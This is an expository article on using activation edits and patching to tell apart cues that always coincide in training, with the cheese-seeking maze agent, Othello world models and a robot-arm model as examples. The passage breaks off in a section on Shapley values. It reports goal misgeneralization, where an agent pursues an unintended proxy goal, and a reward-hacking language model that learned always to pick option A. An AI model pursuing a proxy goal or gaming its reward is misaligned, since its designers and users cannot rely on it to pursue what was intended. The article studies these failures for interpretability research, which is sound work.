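# Editing a network's internal activations to separate cues that always occur together

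## Two cues that always agree, and an edit that moves only one

A neural network computes its output in steps, and each step produces a list of numbers that the next step takes as input. An activation edit changes one of those lists while the network is running. Researchers use such edits to find out which features of the input a network relies on. This is hardest when two features occurred together in every training example, because the network behaves the same in training whichever one it learned to follow. An edit can change the network's internal record of one feature without changing its record of the other, but researchers disagree about what the result means.

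The standard example is a mouse in a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a software agent by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The agent earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese. The mazes varied, so it had to learn to find its way around walls, but the cheese always lay in the top-right corner. After training, the researchers put the cheese in random places. The agent still navigated competently, but it ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. (Some networks from this project trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five squares, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later edited one of those, so in their case the cheese was near the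 corner and not always in it.)

The cheese's position and the corner's position are both cues, or input features that a network could rely on. Two cues are perfectly correlated when the value of each determines the value of the other on every training input.

### Why training cannot tell the two goals apart

An agent that goes to the cheese and an agent that goes to the corner would take the same steps and collect the same reward in every training maze. Reinforcement learning changes an agent only in response to reward, and here the rewards provide no signal that would turn the corner-seeking agent into the cheese-seeking one.

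Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define this problem precisely in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose the intended goal is "go to the cheese" and the proxy, a different goal that earns the same reward throughout training, is "go to the corner". A maze fails to distinguish the two if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Such a maze never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy well. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the matching property for a whole training set-up. Two goals have goal-environment ambiguity if they have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that if the goals diverge badly elsewhere, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal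 in training, then it may return one that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. The proof doesn't show how likely this is.

The agent in the maze showed goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the designers specified the goal correctly, as it did here, since the reward was right in every training maze. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only that the agent *appear* to optimise a different reward, so an observer can establish goal misgeneralization by watching the agent in new mazes, without knowing what goes on inside it.

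Language models can be put in the same position. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. The reward was correct for every training problem, but it could not distinguish solving the problem from choosing A. After this training, one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time on the test and scored about 26%, roughly chance. The same model scored about 67% when it was trained on shuffled options. Larger models of the same family, trained with the same reward on the same always-A questions, mostly went on solving the problems.

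The learner's own biases determine which cue it follows, and these are hard to predict. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents on coloured shapes and found that shape mostly influenced their choices more strongly than colour. They also found that goals from an earlier stage of training persisted after a later stage rewarded something else.

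The obvious remedy is to move the cheese. This creates a decorrelated environment, meaning a real or simulated one in which the two cues take different values. Langosco and colleagues studied a similar game, in which the agent had to reach a coin that normally sat at the end of the level. They found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the outcome. But someone has to think of the proxy, or find it by search, and then be able to build a situation that exposes it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train in such situations once they have identified them, but concede that other assumptions may be needed if no situation available before deployment distinguishes the goals. Editing the network looks attractive in that case.

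### Layers, activations and patches

A layer is one step in a network's computation, and its activation is the vector (a list of numbers) it computes for a given input. When the layers form a simple chain, each layer after the first receives only the activation of the layer before it. A researcher can therefore stop midway, overwrite part of the activation, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The input and the trained weights stay the same, so any change in the output comes from how the later layers respond to the new numbers.

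The simplest edits are made by hand. Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 numbers in a middle layer of the maze network to +5.5, and the agent often headed for the part of the maze that corresponds to that number. Researchers choose the size of a hand-made edit by trial and error, and the network might never compute such a value by itself.

Activation patching, sometimes called an interchange intervention, takes the new values from another run of the same network instead. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a teaching tool for non-experts, illustrates it with landmarks. A language model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The user first runs the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower (the source run) and saves the activation at the word "Tower" in one layer. The user then runs the Colosseum sentence (the base run), but replaces an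 activation at the same layer with the saved one. The model now answers "Paris", so the copied activation was enough to change the city in this sentence.

A patch can only reveal what differs between its two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these sentences will find the parts of the model that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it will miss any part that represents "political leader", because both sentences share that feature.

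Any two training mazes that differ in the position of the cheese also differ in the position of the corner, so patching the whole activation from one maze into the other transfers both cues. To separate them, the researcher has to identify the part of the activation that encodes the cheese and copy only that part.

### A network with two hidden numbers

A very small network shows what a partial edit can achieve. Suppose the mazes come in different sizes, and the network's one middle layer holds two numbers, (a, b). The first records how far to the right the cheese lies and the second how far to the right the corner lies. The output, which is how far to the right the agent will go, is

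output = w_a·a + w_b·b, with w_a + w_b = 1.

The weight w_a measures how much the agent follows the cheese, and w_b how much it follows the corner. In training, a always equals b. If t is their common value, the output is (w_a + w_b)·t, which equals t because the weights sum to 1. The agent therefore behaves the same on all the training data, however much there is, whether it follows only the cheese (w_a = 1), only the corner (w_a = 0) or any mixture of the two.

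Now take a maze where both numbers are 1 and set a to 5, leaving b alone. If w_a is 0.7, the output is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. Other weights give other outputs:

| Weight on the cheese (w_a) | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (5, 5) | Output after the edit to (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The middle columns are training cases and are the same in every row. A researcher can recover the weight from the last column alone, since w_a = (output − b) / (a − b), here 2.8 / 4 = 0.7. On training data, where a = b, the same formula gives zero divided by zero. Statisticians call this a failure of positivity, the requirement that every value of a treatment have some chance of occurring in every kind of case. Patching can also separate the cues. Copying only the first number from a run at (5, 5) into a run at (1, 1) produces (5, 1),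 whereas copying both produces (5, 5) and an output of 5 for every choice of weights.

This assumes that the first number represents the cheese. If it instead represents the corner and the second number represents the cheese, the training activations would still be pairs of equal numbers and the edit would still give 3.8, but the researcher would report a weight of 0.7 on the cheese when 0.7 is the weight on the corner. Methods such as distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation behaves like a chosen variable when patched, are meant to identify which number is which, but they also need a source of data.

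### Training activations, reachable activations and all vectors

The edited state (5, 1) is one that the network never computed in training. To say how unusual it is, it helps to distinguish three sets, each of which contains the one before:

- Training activations are the vectors that training inputs produce. In the small network they all lie on the diagonal line where a = b.
- Reachable activations are the vectors that some possible input produces, whether or not that input occurred in training.
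- All vectors are every list of numbers of the right length, here the whole plane.

If a network's activations encode two cues that always agree in training, the encoded value of one cue determines the encoded value of the other on every training input. An edit that changes only one of these values breaks that relation, so the edited activation cannot equal any training activation. Such an activation is called off-manifold with respect to the training distribution.

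When two cues are less strongly correlated, more edits can separate them without leaving the natural set of activations. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) consider activations that fill a disc of radius r around a centre. Taking the first coordinate from a point at the disc's right edge and the second from a point at its top gives a point outside the disc, at distance r√2 from the centre. They show that swapping coordinates will eventually leave the natural set for nearly any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. Many swaps in a disc still stay inside it, whereas on a diagonal line every swap between two different points leaves the line.

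The earlier layers determine whether any input can produce the edited state. Suppose they compute a from the pixels of the cheese and b from the outline of the walls. Then a maze with its cheese at 5 and its corner at 1 produces (5, 1), and the agent in that maze behaves as it does under the edit. Suppose instead that the earlier layers average the two positions and write the average into both places. The same maze then gives (3, 3) and an output of 3 for any weights, and no input gives (5, 1), but the edit still returns 3.8. Both versions of the network produce the same activations throughout training, so inspecting those activations will not reveal which version one has.

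Steering a language model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations to shift its behaviour, generally produces activations that no prompt can produce (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*). Prompts are countable, so the activations they produce are scattered points in a continuous space, and under mild assumptions the probability that a steered activation lands exactly on one of them is zero. The theorem does not establish how close the nearest reachable activation is, and a near miss might make no difference to the output.

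Whether a real maze can produce the edited values matters because the later layers may behave differently when a and b differ. Suppose we add a term to the small network's output that is zero when a and b are within 1 of each other, and otherwise equals half the amount by which their gap exceeds 1. The network's outputs in training stay the same, because a and b always agree there. After the edit, the gap is 4, which exceeds 1 by 3, so the output rises from 3.8 to 5.3 and the formula gives an impossible weight of 1.075. If a real maze can produce (5, 1), the extra term is part of how the agent would behave there. Otherwise, the edit has measured an effect that never occurs in a real maze.

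Researchers interpret edits like this one in three ways. Some treat an edit as direct evidence about the network, reasoning that if changing only the encoding of a feature shifts the output as expected, the network uses that feature. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) interprets edits to a language model's encoding of grammar this way. Others, including Grant and colleagues, and Liu and Chen in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), warn that an edit can trigger computations the network never uses on natural inputs, and so produce the expected answer by the wrong route. The third view is that an edit is only a substitute for a new environment, much as *CausaLM* (2020) proposed altering a model's representation of a text where rewriting the text itself would be hard. On this view, the edit is useful only to the extent that its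 result matches what the network would do if the cues actually occurred separately.

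## Moving the encoded cheese in a maze-solving agent

In a network with two hidden numbers, changing one without the other is easy. Mini and colleagues tried something similar in a trained agent with 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training sets), where nobody knew in advance which activations encoded the position of the cheese.

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks. For network n, they placed the cheese at random in the top-right n×n squares of each maze, so network 1 was the only one trained with the cheese always in the corner. Mini and colleagues chose network 5. It receives the whole maze as a 64×64 colour image, then picks one of four moves or stays put.

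When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, this agent followed both cues. The researchers tested it in mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner diverge. In 5,239 runs through such mazes with the cheese outside the training region, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the path distance from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was near the corner or near the decision square. The weight this agent puts on the cheese therefore depends on the maze, unlike the small network's single weight w_a.

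### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers edited a layer about halfway through the network. Its activation consists of 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. By moving the cheese around, they picked out by eye eleven channels whose high values moved with the cheese.

Mini and colleagues then tested their choice of eleven channels by activation patching, which they call resampling. They replaced the channels' activations with those from a second maze with different walls. If the channels record only where the cheese is, a patch from a maze with its cheese in the same place should change nothing, and a patch from a maze with its cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the patch changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different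 place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Mini and colleagues conclude from the 11% that the channels also have a weak effect unrelated to the cheese's position.

The 40% counts every change of action, including changes that don't take the agent towards the new location. In the paper's examples, the agent went to the new location when that location was near the top-right corner. When the patch came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent mostly headed for the top right instead. The agent often ignores real cheese that far away too, so the patch did not necessarily fail.

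An appendix contains a weaker result. The researchers measured how much patching changed the agent's action probabilities, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, and repeated the test with eleven randomly chosen channels.

| Channels patched | Source maze has cheese in the same place | Source maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
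| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position in the source maze affects the result of patching the chosen channels but makes little difference when random channels are patched, as expected. But even when the cheese has not moved, patching the chosen channels changes behaviour more than patching random ones, which is hard to explain if the chosen channels carry only the cheese's position. The authors admit that the results are weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely right. They suggest that they may have picked channels with large effects in general, and that the average could hide big changes at a few important squares.

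### Changing one number out of 32,768

The researchers set a single number in channel 55 to +5.5. Real cheese usually produces values of around 0.6 in that channel. They tuned the size of the edit on one maze. The agent often followed the edit, even when this took it past real cheese, but it sometimes ignored the edit.

To measure how well the edit worked, they took the shortest path from the start to a target square and multiplied together the probabilities that the agent makes the right move at each step. Long paths would always score badly on that product, so they took its nth root, where n is the number of steps:

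score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

An agent that makes the right move with probability 0.9 at every step scores 0.9 on a path of any length. The score can be much higher than the chance of completing the path. If an agent makes nine of the right moves with probability 0.95 each and the tenth with probability 0.05, it completes the path about 3% of the time but scores 0.71.

The edit to channel 55 scored 0.647 on 13×13 mazes, averaged over all the open squares, while setting one number in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 scored 0.695. The researchers removed the cheese from these mazes to reduce noise.

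For comparison, Mini and colleagues left the network unedited and placed real cheese on each square in turn. This worked better than any of the edits, but the paper shows the result only as a heatmap, without an average, so the size of the gap is unknown. They conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. The fact that small edits to eleven channels worked better than a much larger edit to one supports this. Since the mazes used for the edits contained no cheese, any channel the researchers missed would still have encoded its absence, and the later layers would have received contradictory information.

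The gap could also arise because the researchers chose the edited values by hand. Real cheese would not produce a lone +5.5 in channel 55, and artificial values might steer the agent less well than natural ones even if the edit included every relevant channel. Patching could help separate the two explanations. If a researcher copied all eleven channels from a run with real cheese at the target, the values would be natural, so any remaining shortfall would point to missing channels. The published scores cover only the hand-made edits.

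Retargeting also worked much better for targets near the path between the start and the top-right corner. A 2023 summary of the paper, *Cheese vector paper*, plots the score against the target's distance from that path. The score fell from about 0.9 for targets on the path to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away. At every distance, the edited agent still scored higher than the unedited one.

A failure far from the corner could mean that the edit encoded the cheese properly but the agent gives distant cheese little weight, or that the edit encoded the cheese badly. Only the runs with real cheese can distinguish these explanations, and those runs need an environment where the cheese isn't always in the corner, the kind of environment the edit was supposed to make unnecessary.

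### Vectors that work in one direction

Mini and colleagues also edited activations using a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it. They computed the vector once, with the agent at its starting square, and subtracted it at every step of the run. Over 100 mazes, the median probability that the agent would turn towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the vector instead had no effect.

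The top-right vector showed the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the agent to the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. To make this vector, the researchers altered a maze so that the agent could reach a square higher up in that corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

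In the small two-number network, adding a vector and subtracting it would shift the output by equal amounts in opposite directions. The real agent's later layers don't work that way, so no single formula will recover a weight on the cheese from one edit. Part of the asymmetry may arise simply because an agent that already turns towards the cheese with probability 0.81 has limited room to do so more often. The team suggests that subtracting the cheese vector stops the later layers from detecting the cheese, whereas adding it only repeats information they already receive. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image, though in a few it did not. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese lay within about two squares of the original position.

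In the online discussion of the work by Mini and colleagues, a reader asked why they described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that motivation must eventually reduce to mechanical parts like this one. The reader's interpretation is more useful for separating two cues. A researcher who wants to know how much the agent follows the cheese should change only the agent's record of the cheese's position, because an edit that changed how strongly the agent follows the cheese would alter the quantity being measured.

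Turner, a co-author of the paper, describes the top-right vector in more detail in *Maze-solving agents* (2023). He was puzzled that such edits work at all, because he expected activations so unlike the usual ones to break the network's computations. In one maze, the agent still behaved fairly sensibly after he added ten times the vector, and it started going down and left only at twenty times. So competent behaviour after an edit is poor evidence that the edited activation is close to one the network would produce by itself.

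### What training mazes alone would have shown

These experiments used unfamiliar mazes at every important stage. The researchers found the eleven channels by moving the cheese to places where it never lay in training, and they computed the retargeting scores in mazes with no cheese, which the agent also never saw in training. This was reasonable, because they wanted to understand the network and had the mazes available. But the experiments therefore do not test whether someone with only training data could have found the right channels and edited them.

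The two cues were also not perfectly correlated in network 5. The team pointed out in the same discussion that reaching the top-right 5×5 region did not by itself earn the reward. The agent still had to find the cheese among as many as 25 squares, so training favoured encoding the cheese's exact position. Small mazes weakened the correlation further, because the region covers the whole of a maze five squares wide. Moving the encoded cheese within the region may therefore match a situation that occurred in training, but moving it to the bottom left of a large maze does not. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) used the same game with regions of different sizes and found that agents were more likely to generalise correctly when the region was larger.

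Turner tried the cheese vector on the other networks, and it worked on essentially all of them except network 1, which is the real case of two cues that always agree. It had no effect there because network 1 never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. This is consistent with a network that gives the cheese no weight, but the new mazes had already shown that. We also can't tell from this result whether network 1 encodes the cheese and ignores it or never encodes it.

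A reader of the team's post proposed an experiment closer to a test on training states. It would leave the cheese in the top-right region, as in training, and edit the activations to send the agent elsewhere in the largest mazes. One of the researchers guessed that this would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but said they had not checked. The test would still have used channels that the team identified in new mazes.

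*Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy*, a capstone project from an AI safety training programme, shows how training mazes could have misled the researchers. It also studied network 5, but examined a later layer and found channels that push the agent in particular directions. A high total in channel 73 makes the agent go right, and a high total in channel 121 makes it go up. The project placed the agent at decision squares where channel 73 was high. When the cheese was in the training region, the path to the cheese led right in 98% of cases. When the cheese was elsewhere, that path led right in only 33% of cases, and in the rest the path to the corner led right. The agent went right 98% of the time in both conditions.

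Someone with only the training region would have had good evidence, from squares where the cheese and the corner lay in different directions, that channel 73 points to the cheese. That label would still have been wrong for the mazes that mattered. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because decision squares in the training region tend to be closer to the cheese and the author did not correct for this. The channels do affect behaviour. When the author set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%.

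### Later edits to goals in other agents

Researchers have since edited goals in several other kinds of agent. The closest successor is *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town. It studies an agent trained on Heist, a maze game in which the player collects up to three keys before reaching a gem. The keys always come in the order blue, green, red, so a key's colour and its place in the order are perfectly correlated in training. When tested in a cross-shaped maze without locks, where it could go straight to any of the four objects, the agent chose the blue key first 93% of the time.

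The author could change this by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. But this network had no counterpart to the eleven cheese channels. The same channels responded to all the objects, at different strengths, so neither key had its own set to copy. When the author changed single locations within a channel, most of the successful edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. According to the summary, such edits may work through a different mechanism from the one the agent normally uses to choose a target.

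A gentler edit, which set the activations for a region of the maze to zero, a value within their normal range, made the agent avoid that region in every test. After the objects were shuffled, the agent avoided the region whichever object was there, so the edit controlled where the agent went and not which object it pursued. If the objects had stayed in their original places, the edit could have been mistaken for a change of target.

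Some experiments change an agent's route without changing its goal. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from activations, to find directions that represent planned moves. In tests on 200 handmade levels, adding these directions at chosen squares could make the agent solve a level by a longer route than necessary. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made more precise edits and tested them on 24,000 data points from standard levels. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which researchers gave every state in one room a representation opposite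 to that of the goal, and the agent took a route around the room. These experiments show that an agent's plans can be changed by editing its activations, but because the goal stayed the same, they can't show which of two cues defined it.

A more direct comparison is π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) edited it in a simulator in *Editing the Goal*. One scene had two black bowls, and the instruction told the robot to pick up the one on the stove. Without changing the instruction, the researchers replaced the model's internal features for the word "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet". They obtained these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a small number of active components. After the edit to an early layer, the robot picked up the other bowl and completed the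 task in 20 of 20 runs. It never did so when they swapped in random features instead. In some other scenes and with another kind of autoencoder, random swaps often worked too.

The robot's ordinary benchmark also had correlated cues. On one set of tasks, the model succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with no instruction at all, which suggests that the scene alone was often enough to identify the task. The researchers therefore kept only scenes in which the instruction mattered. They also tested the unedited robot with the alternative instruction, and it completed the alternative task nearly every time. Because the model could receive either instruction in the same scene, they could compare the effect of the edit with the effect of actually changing the instruction.

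Their results also support Mini and colleagues' explanation for why editing activations works less well than moving the real cheese, which is that an edit can miss other copies of the same information. Replacing the activations at the goal word redirected the robot up to layer 6 when the two instructions differed in an object's location, but only up to layer 2 when they differed in which object to pick up. When the researchers also replaced the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, the edit worked up to layer 13. Information about the goal had evidently spread well beyond the goal word by the middle of the network.

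A change in an agent's actions doesn't guarantee a change in its goal. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, includes an exploratory test in which researchers replaced a model's internal representation of the future with one from a run with a different target. The actions changed, but the test did not establish that the changes favoured the new target. Only two of the comparisons involved clearly different targets, and in those the commanded movement shifted about 4 mm away from the new target relative to the old one. The 40% figure for the maze agent has the same weakness because it counts changed actions without checking their direction.

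No published experiment appears to have used training states alone to find and edit the representation of one of two perfectly correlated cues, and only then tested the resulting prediction in an environment that separates them. Researchers who want to know what an agent learned to pursue still mostly build such an environment. Brown and Young tested their maze agents on 276 pairs of objects without editing any activations. They found the agents' choices consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would favour in about 90% of the held-out pairs.

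## The view that an edit is direct evidence about the network

Researchers who treat an edit as direct evidence start from the fact that a trained network is a fixed function. Its response to an edit is therefore a fact about the network. For example, the small two-number network with w_a = 0.7 returns 3.8 for the state (5, 1), whether or not any maze could produce that state.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine a science of the mind in which researchers could record every neuron and change any of them. They point out that people who study artificial networks can often do this already, limited only by available computing power. These researchers can inspect the network's mechanism even if they have no environment that separates the cues.

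### Patching as a test of an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a detailed system carries out a simpler algorithm. It treats both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value. The network L implements the algorithm H if every relevant intervention i on the network has a counterpart ω(i) in the algorithm, and the two give matching results:

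τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. The equation covers interventions as well as ordinary runs, so a network can give the right answers and still fail the test.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a child or a network sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the same relation holds in both. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One natural algorithm works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test a network for this algorithm, a researcher runs it on two matching pairs and replaces the part of the activation that supposedly records the first result with the same part from a run whose first pair did not match. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change from yes to no, even though its input still shows two matching pairs. Interchange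 intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements that produce the predicted answer.

The same test applies to the small maze network. After a patch to (5, 1), the algorithm "go to the cheese" would output 5 and "go to the corner" would output 1. The network outputs 3.8, so it implements neither.

Geiger and colleagues distinguish between kinds of intervention that can support such a claim. Their broadest definition allows interventions that put the network in states that no input produces. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, is limited to interventions constrained by what happens in the network on actual inputs. Interchange interventions satisfy the stricter definition because they set a variable to a value it takes on some actual input. This restriction applies to each variable separately, however, so copying a = 5 from a training run at (5, 5) into a training run at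 (1, 1) satisfies it, although no training run produces the combination (5, 1). The theory therefore permits the edit that separates two perfectly correlated cues. It gives less support to Mini and colleagues' edit of +5.5 in channel 55, unless some maze produces a value that high.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of units, so the theory also lets researchers re-describe a layer before they test it. In earlier work on the two-pairs task, Geiger and other colleagues could not match the algorithm to groups of units in a trained network, but they could after rotating the layer's axes. However, Geiger and colleagues also discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others, who proved that if any reversible re-description is allowed, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Because "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner"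 both solve the training mazes, a researcher who allowed any such re-description and tested only on those mazes could find either algorithm in the network.

Geiger and colleagues accept this result. In their view, even a contrived re-description gives a researcher real control over the network, which is enough for a minimal definition of implementation. They deny that it is always enough for an explanation, which should also help predict what the network will do on untried inputs. They expect a description to help with such predictions only when it fits how the network operates. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear re-descriptions helped predict behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed. But they also warn that a variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs that researchers used to find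 it. If the cues are perfectly correlated and there is no other environment, that set is the training data.

### What counts as a possible intervention

This view draws on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward proposes that X causes Y when some possible intervention on X would change Y in a regular way. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that it changes Y only through X. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, gives the example of a drug that does nothing in itself but helps patients through a placebo effect. Handing out the drug is not a surgical intervention on whether patients take it, because it affects recovery by another route.

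Woodward requires only that an intervention be logically possible. It need not be within human power or even compatible with the laws of nature. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can change it. Activation edits easily meet this standard, since researchers routinely carry them out.

*Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, published with the encyclopedia entry, points out that an equation linking the moon's pull to the tides can be solved for either quantity, so being able to plug in numbers does not show which one is the cause. Networks also avoid this difficulty, because a network's code fixes which numbers are computed from which.

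Woodward's other conditions are harder to meet. One rules out ambiguous manipulations. For example, many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, and temperature counts as a cause of an effect only if all or nearly all of those arrangements lead to that effect. "Moving the encoded cheese" does not obviously meet this condition. Mini and colleagues moved it by changing one channel and by changing eleven, and the agent followed the two edits to different degrees. The effect of moving the cheese therefore has no single value until a researcher specifies which change to the activation counts as moving it.

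Another condition, independent fixability, applies to the set of variables as a whole. It must be possible to set each variable to any of its values, whatever values the others take. This is one of the requirements Woodward proposes in *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015), where he observes that researchers can reach different causal conclusions depending on the variables they start with, and argues that some choices are better than others. Correlation alone does not violate this condition. The cheese and the corner always coincided in training only because of how the designers generated the mazes, and anyone can draw a maze with the cheese elsewhere.

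Cues tied together by logic or definition are not independently fixable. No polygon, for example, has three sides and four angles. Suppose a network stored the number of sides in one unit and the number of angles in another. Separate units can always be fixed independently, so a researcher could set these to 3 and 4 and record the output. The output would show how the later layers combine the two units, but not how the network treats three-sided figures with four angles, because no such figures exist.

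### Boards that no game of Othello can reach

The best-known evidence that a network edited into an impossible state need not produce nonsense comes from Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

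Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. At the best layer, the probes had an error rate of about 1.7%. To flip a disc in the model's encoded board, the researchers adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe predicted the other colour. One edit was not enough, because later layers also receive information from earlier moves, which the edit does not change. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each later layer, and the reversals stopped.

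They made 1,000 edits that produced boards a legal game could reach, and 1,000 that produced boards it could not. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

| Edited board | Errors per board, no edit | Errors per board, after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
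| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Both lists have the same length, so every illegal move included takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.06 therefore means that the model made a mistake on at most 3% of the unreachable boards. This is hard to explain as recall of boards from training. The later layers seem to apply the rules of Othello to whatever board the activation encodes.

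This strongly supports the direct-evidence view, but the maze case differs in two ways. Across 20 million games, the contents of one Othello square vary a good deal relative to those of another, so training favored encoding the squares separately. Training did not favor separate encodings of the cheese and the corner in the maze agent when the cheese was always in the corner. The Othello rules also determine which moves are legal on the edited board, so the researchers could check the model's answers. The maze agent has no correct destination when its encoded cheese is at 5 and its encoded corner is at 1. The researcher is trying to find out how the agent responds in that case, so the response alone can't show whether the edit went wrong.

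Later work changed the description of what the model encodes. Li and colleagues had concluded that the encoding was non-linear, because linear probes for black and white discs were wrong on more than 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead probed for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and their linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. They could then flip a disc just by adding a vector at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Li and colleagues' edits had worked well even though a simpler description of the encoding was available, so a successful edit doesn't show that the researcher has found the best description of what was edited. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since extended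 the probing to several other language models.

Nanda and colleagues also found that from about move 30, the model often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. They suggest that it may use shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of the empty ones are legal moves. Yet when they edited the encoded board in 1,000 endgames, the predictions still followed the edit, with 0.112 errors per board. The edits show that later layers respond to the encoded board, but they don't show that the unedited model used it to produce its answer, since it may have used a shortcut instead.

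### The same dispute about input features

Researchers had already argued over a similar problem with a model's inputs. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide a prediction among the model's input features. The calculation reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages over every possible order. Researchers disagreed about how to fill in the features that are still hidden. The interventional method draws their values at random from the data, regardless of the features already revealed, so it can create combinations that never occur. The observational method draws them from cases that match the revealed features.

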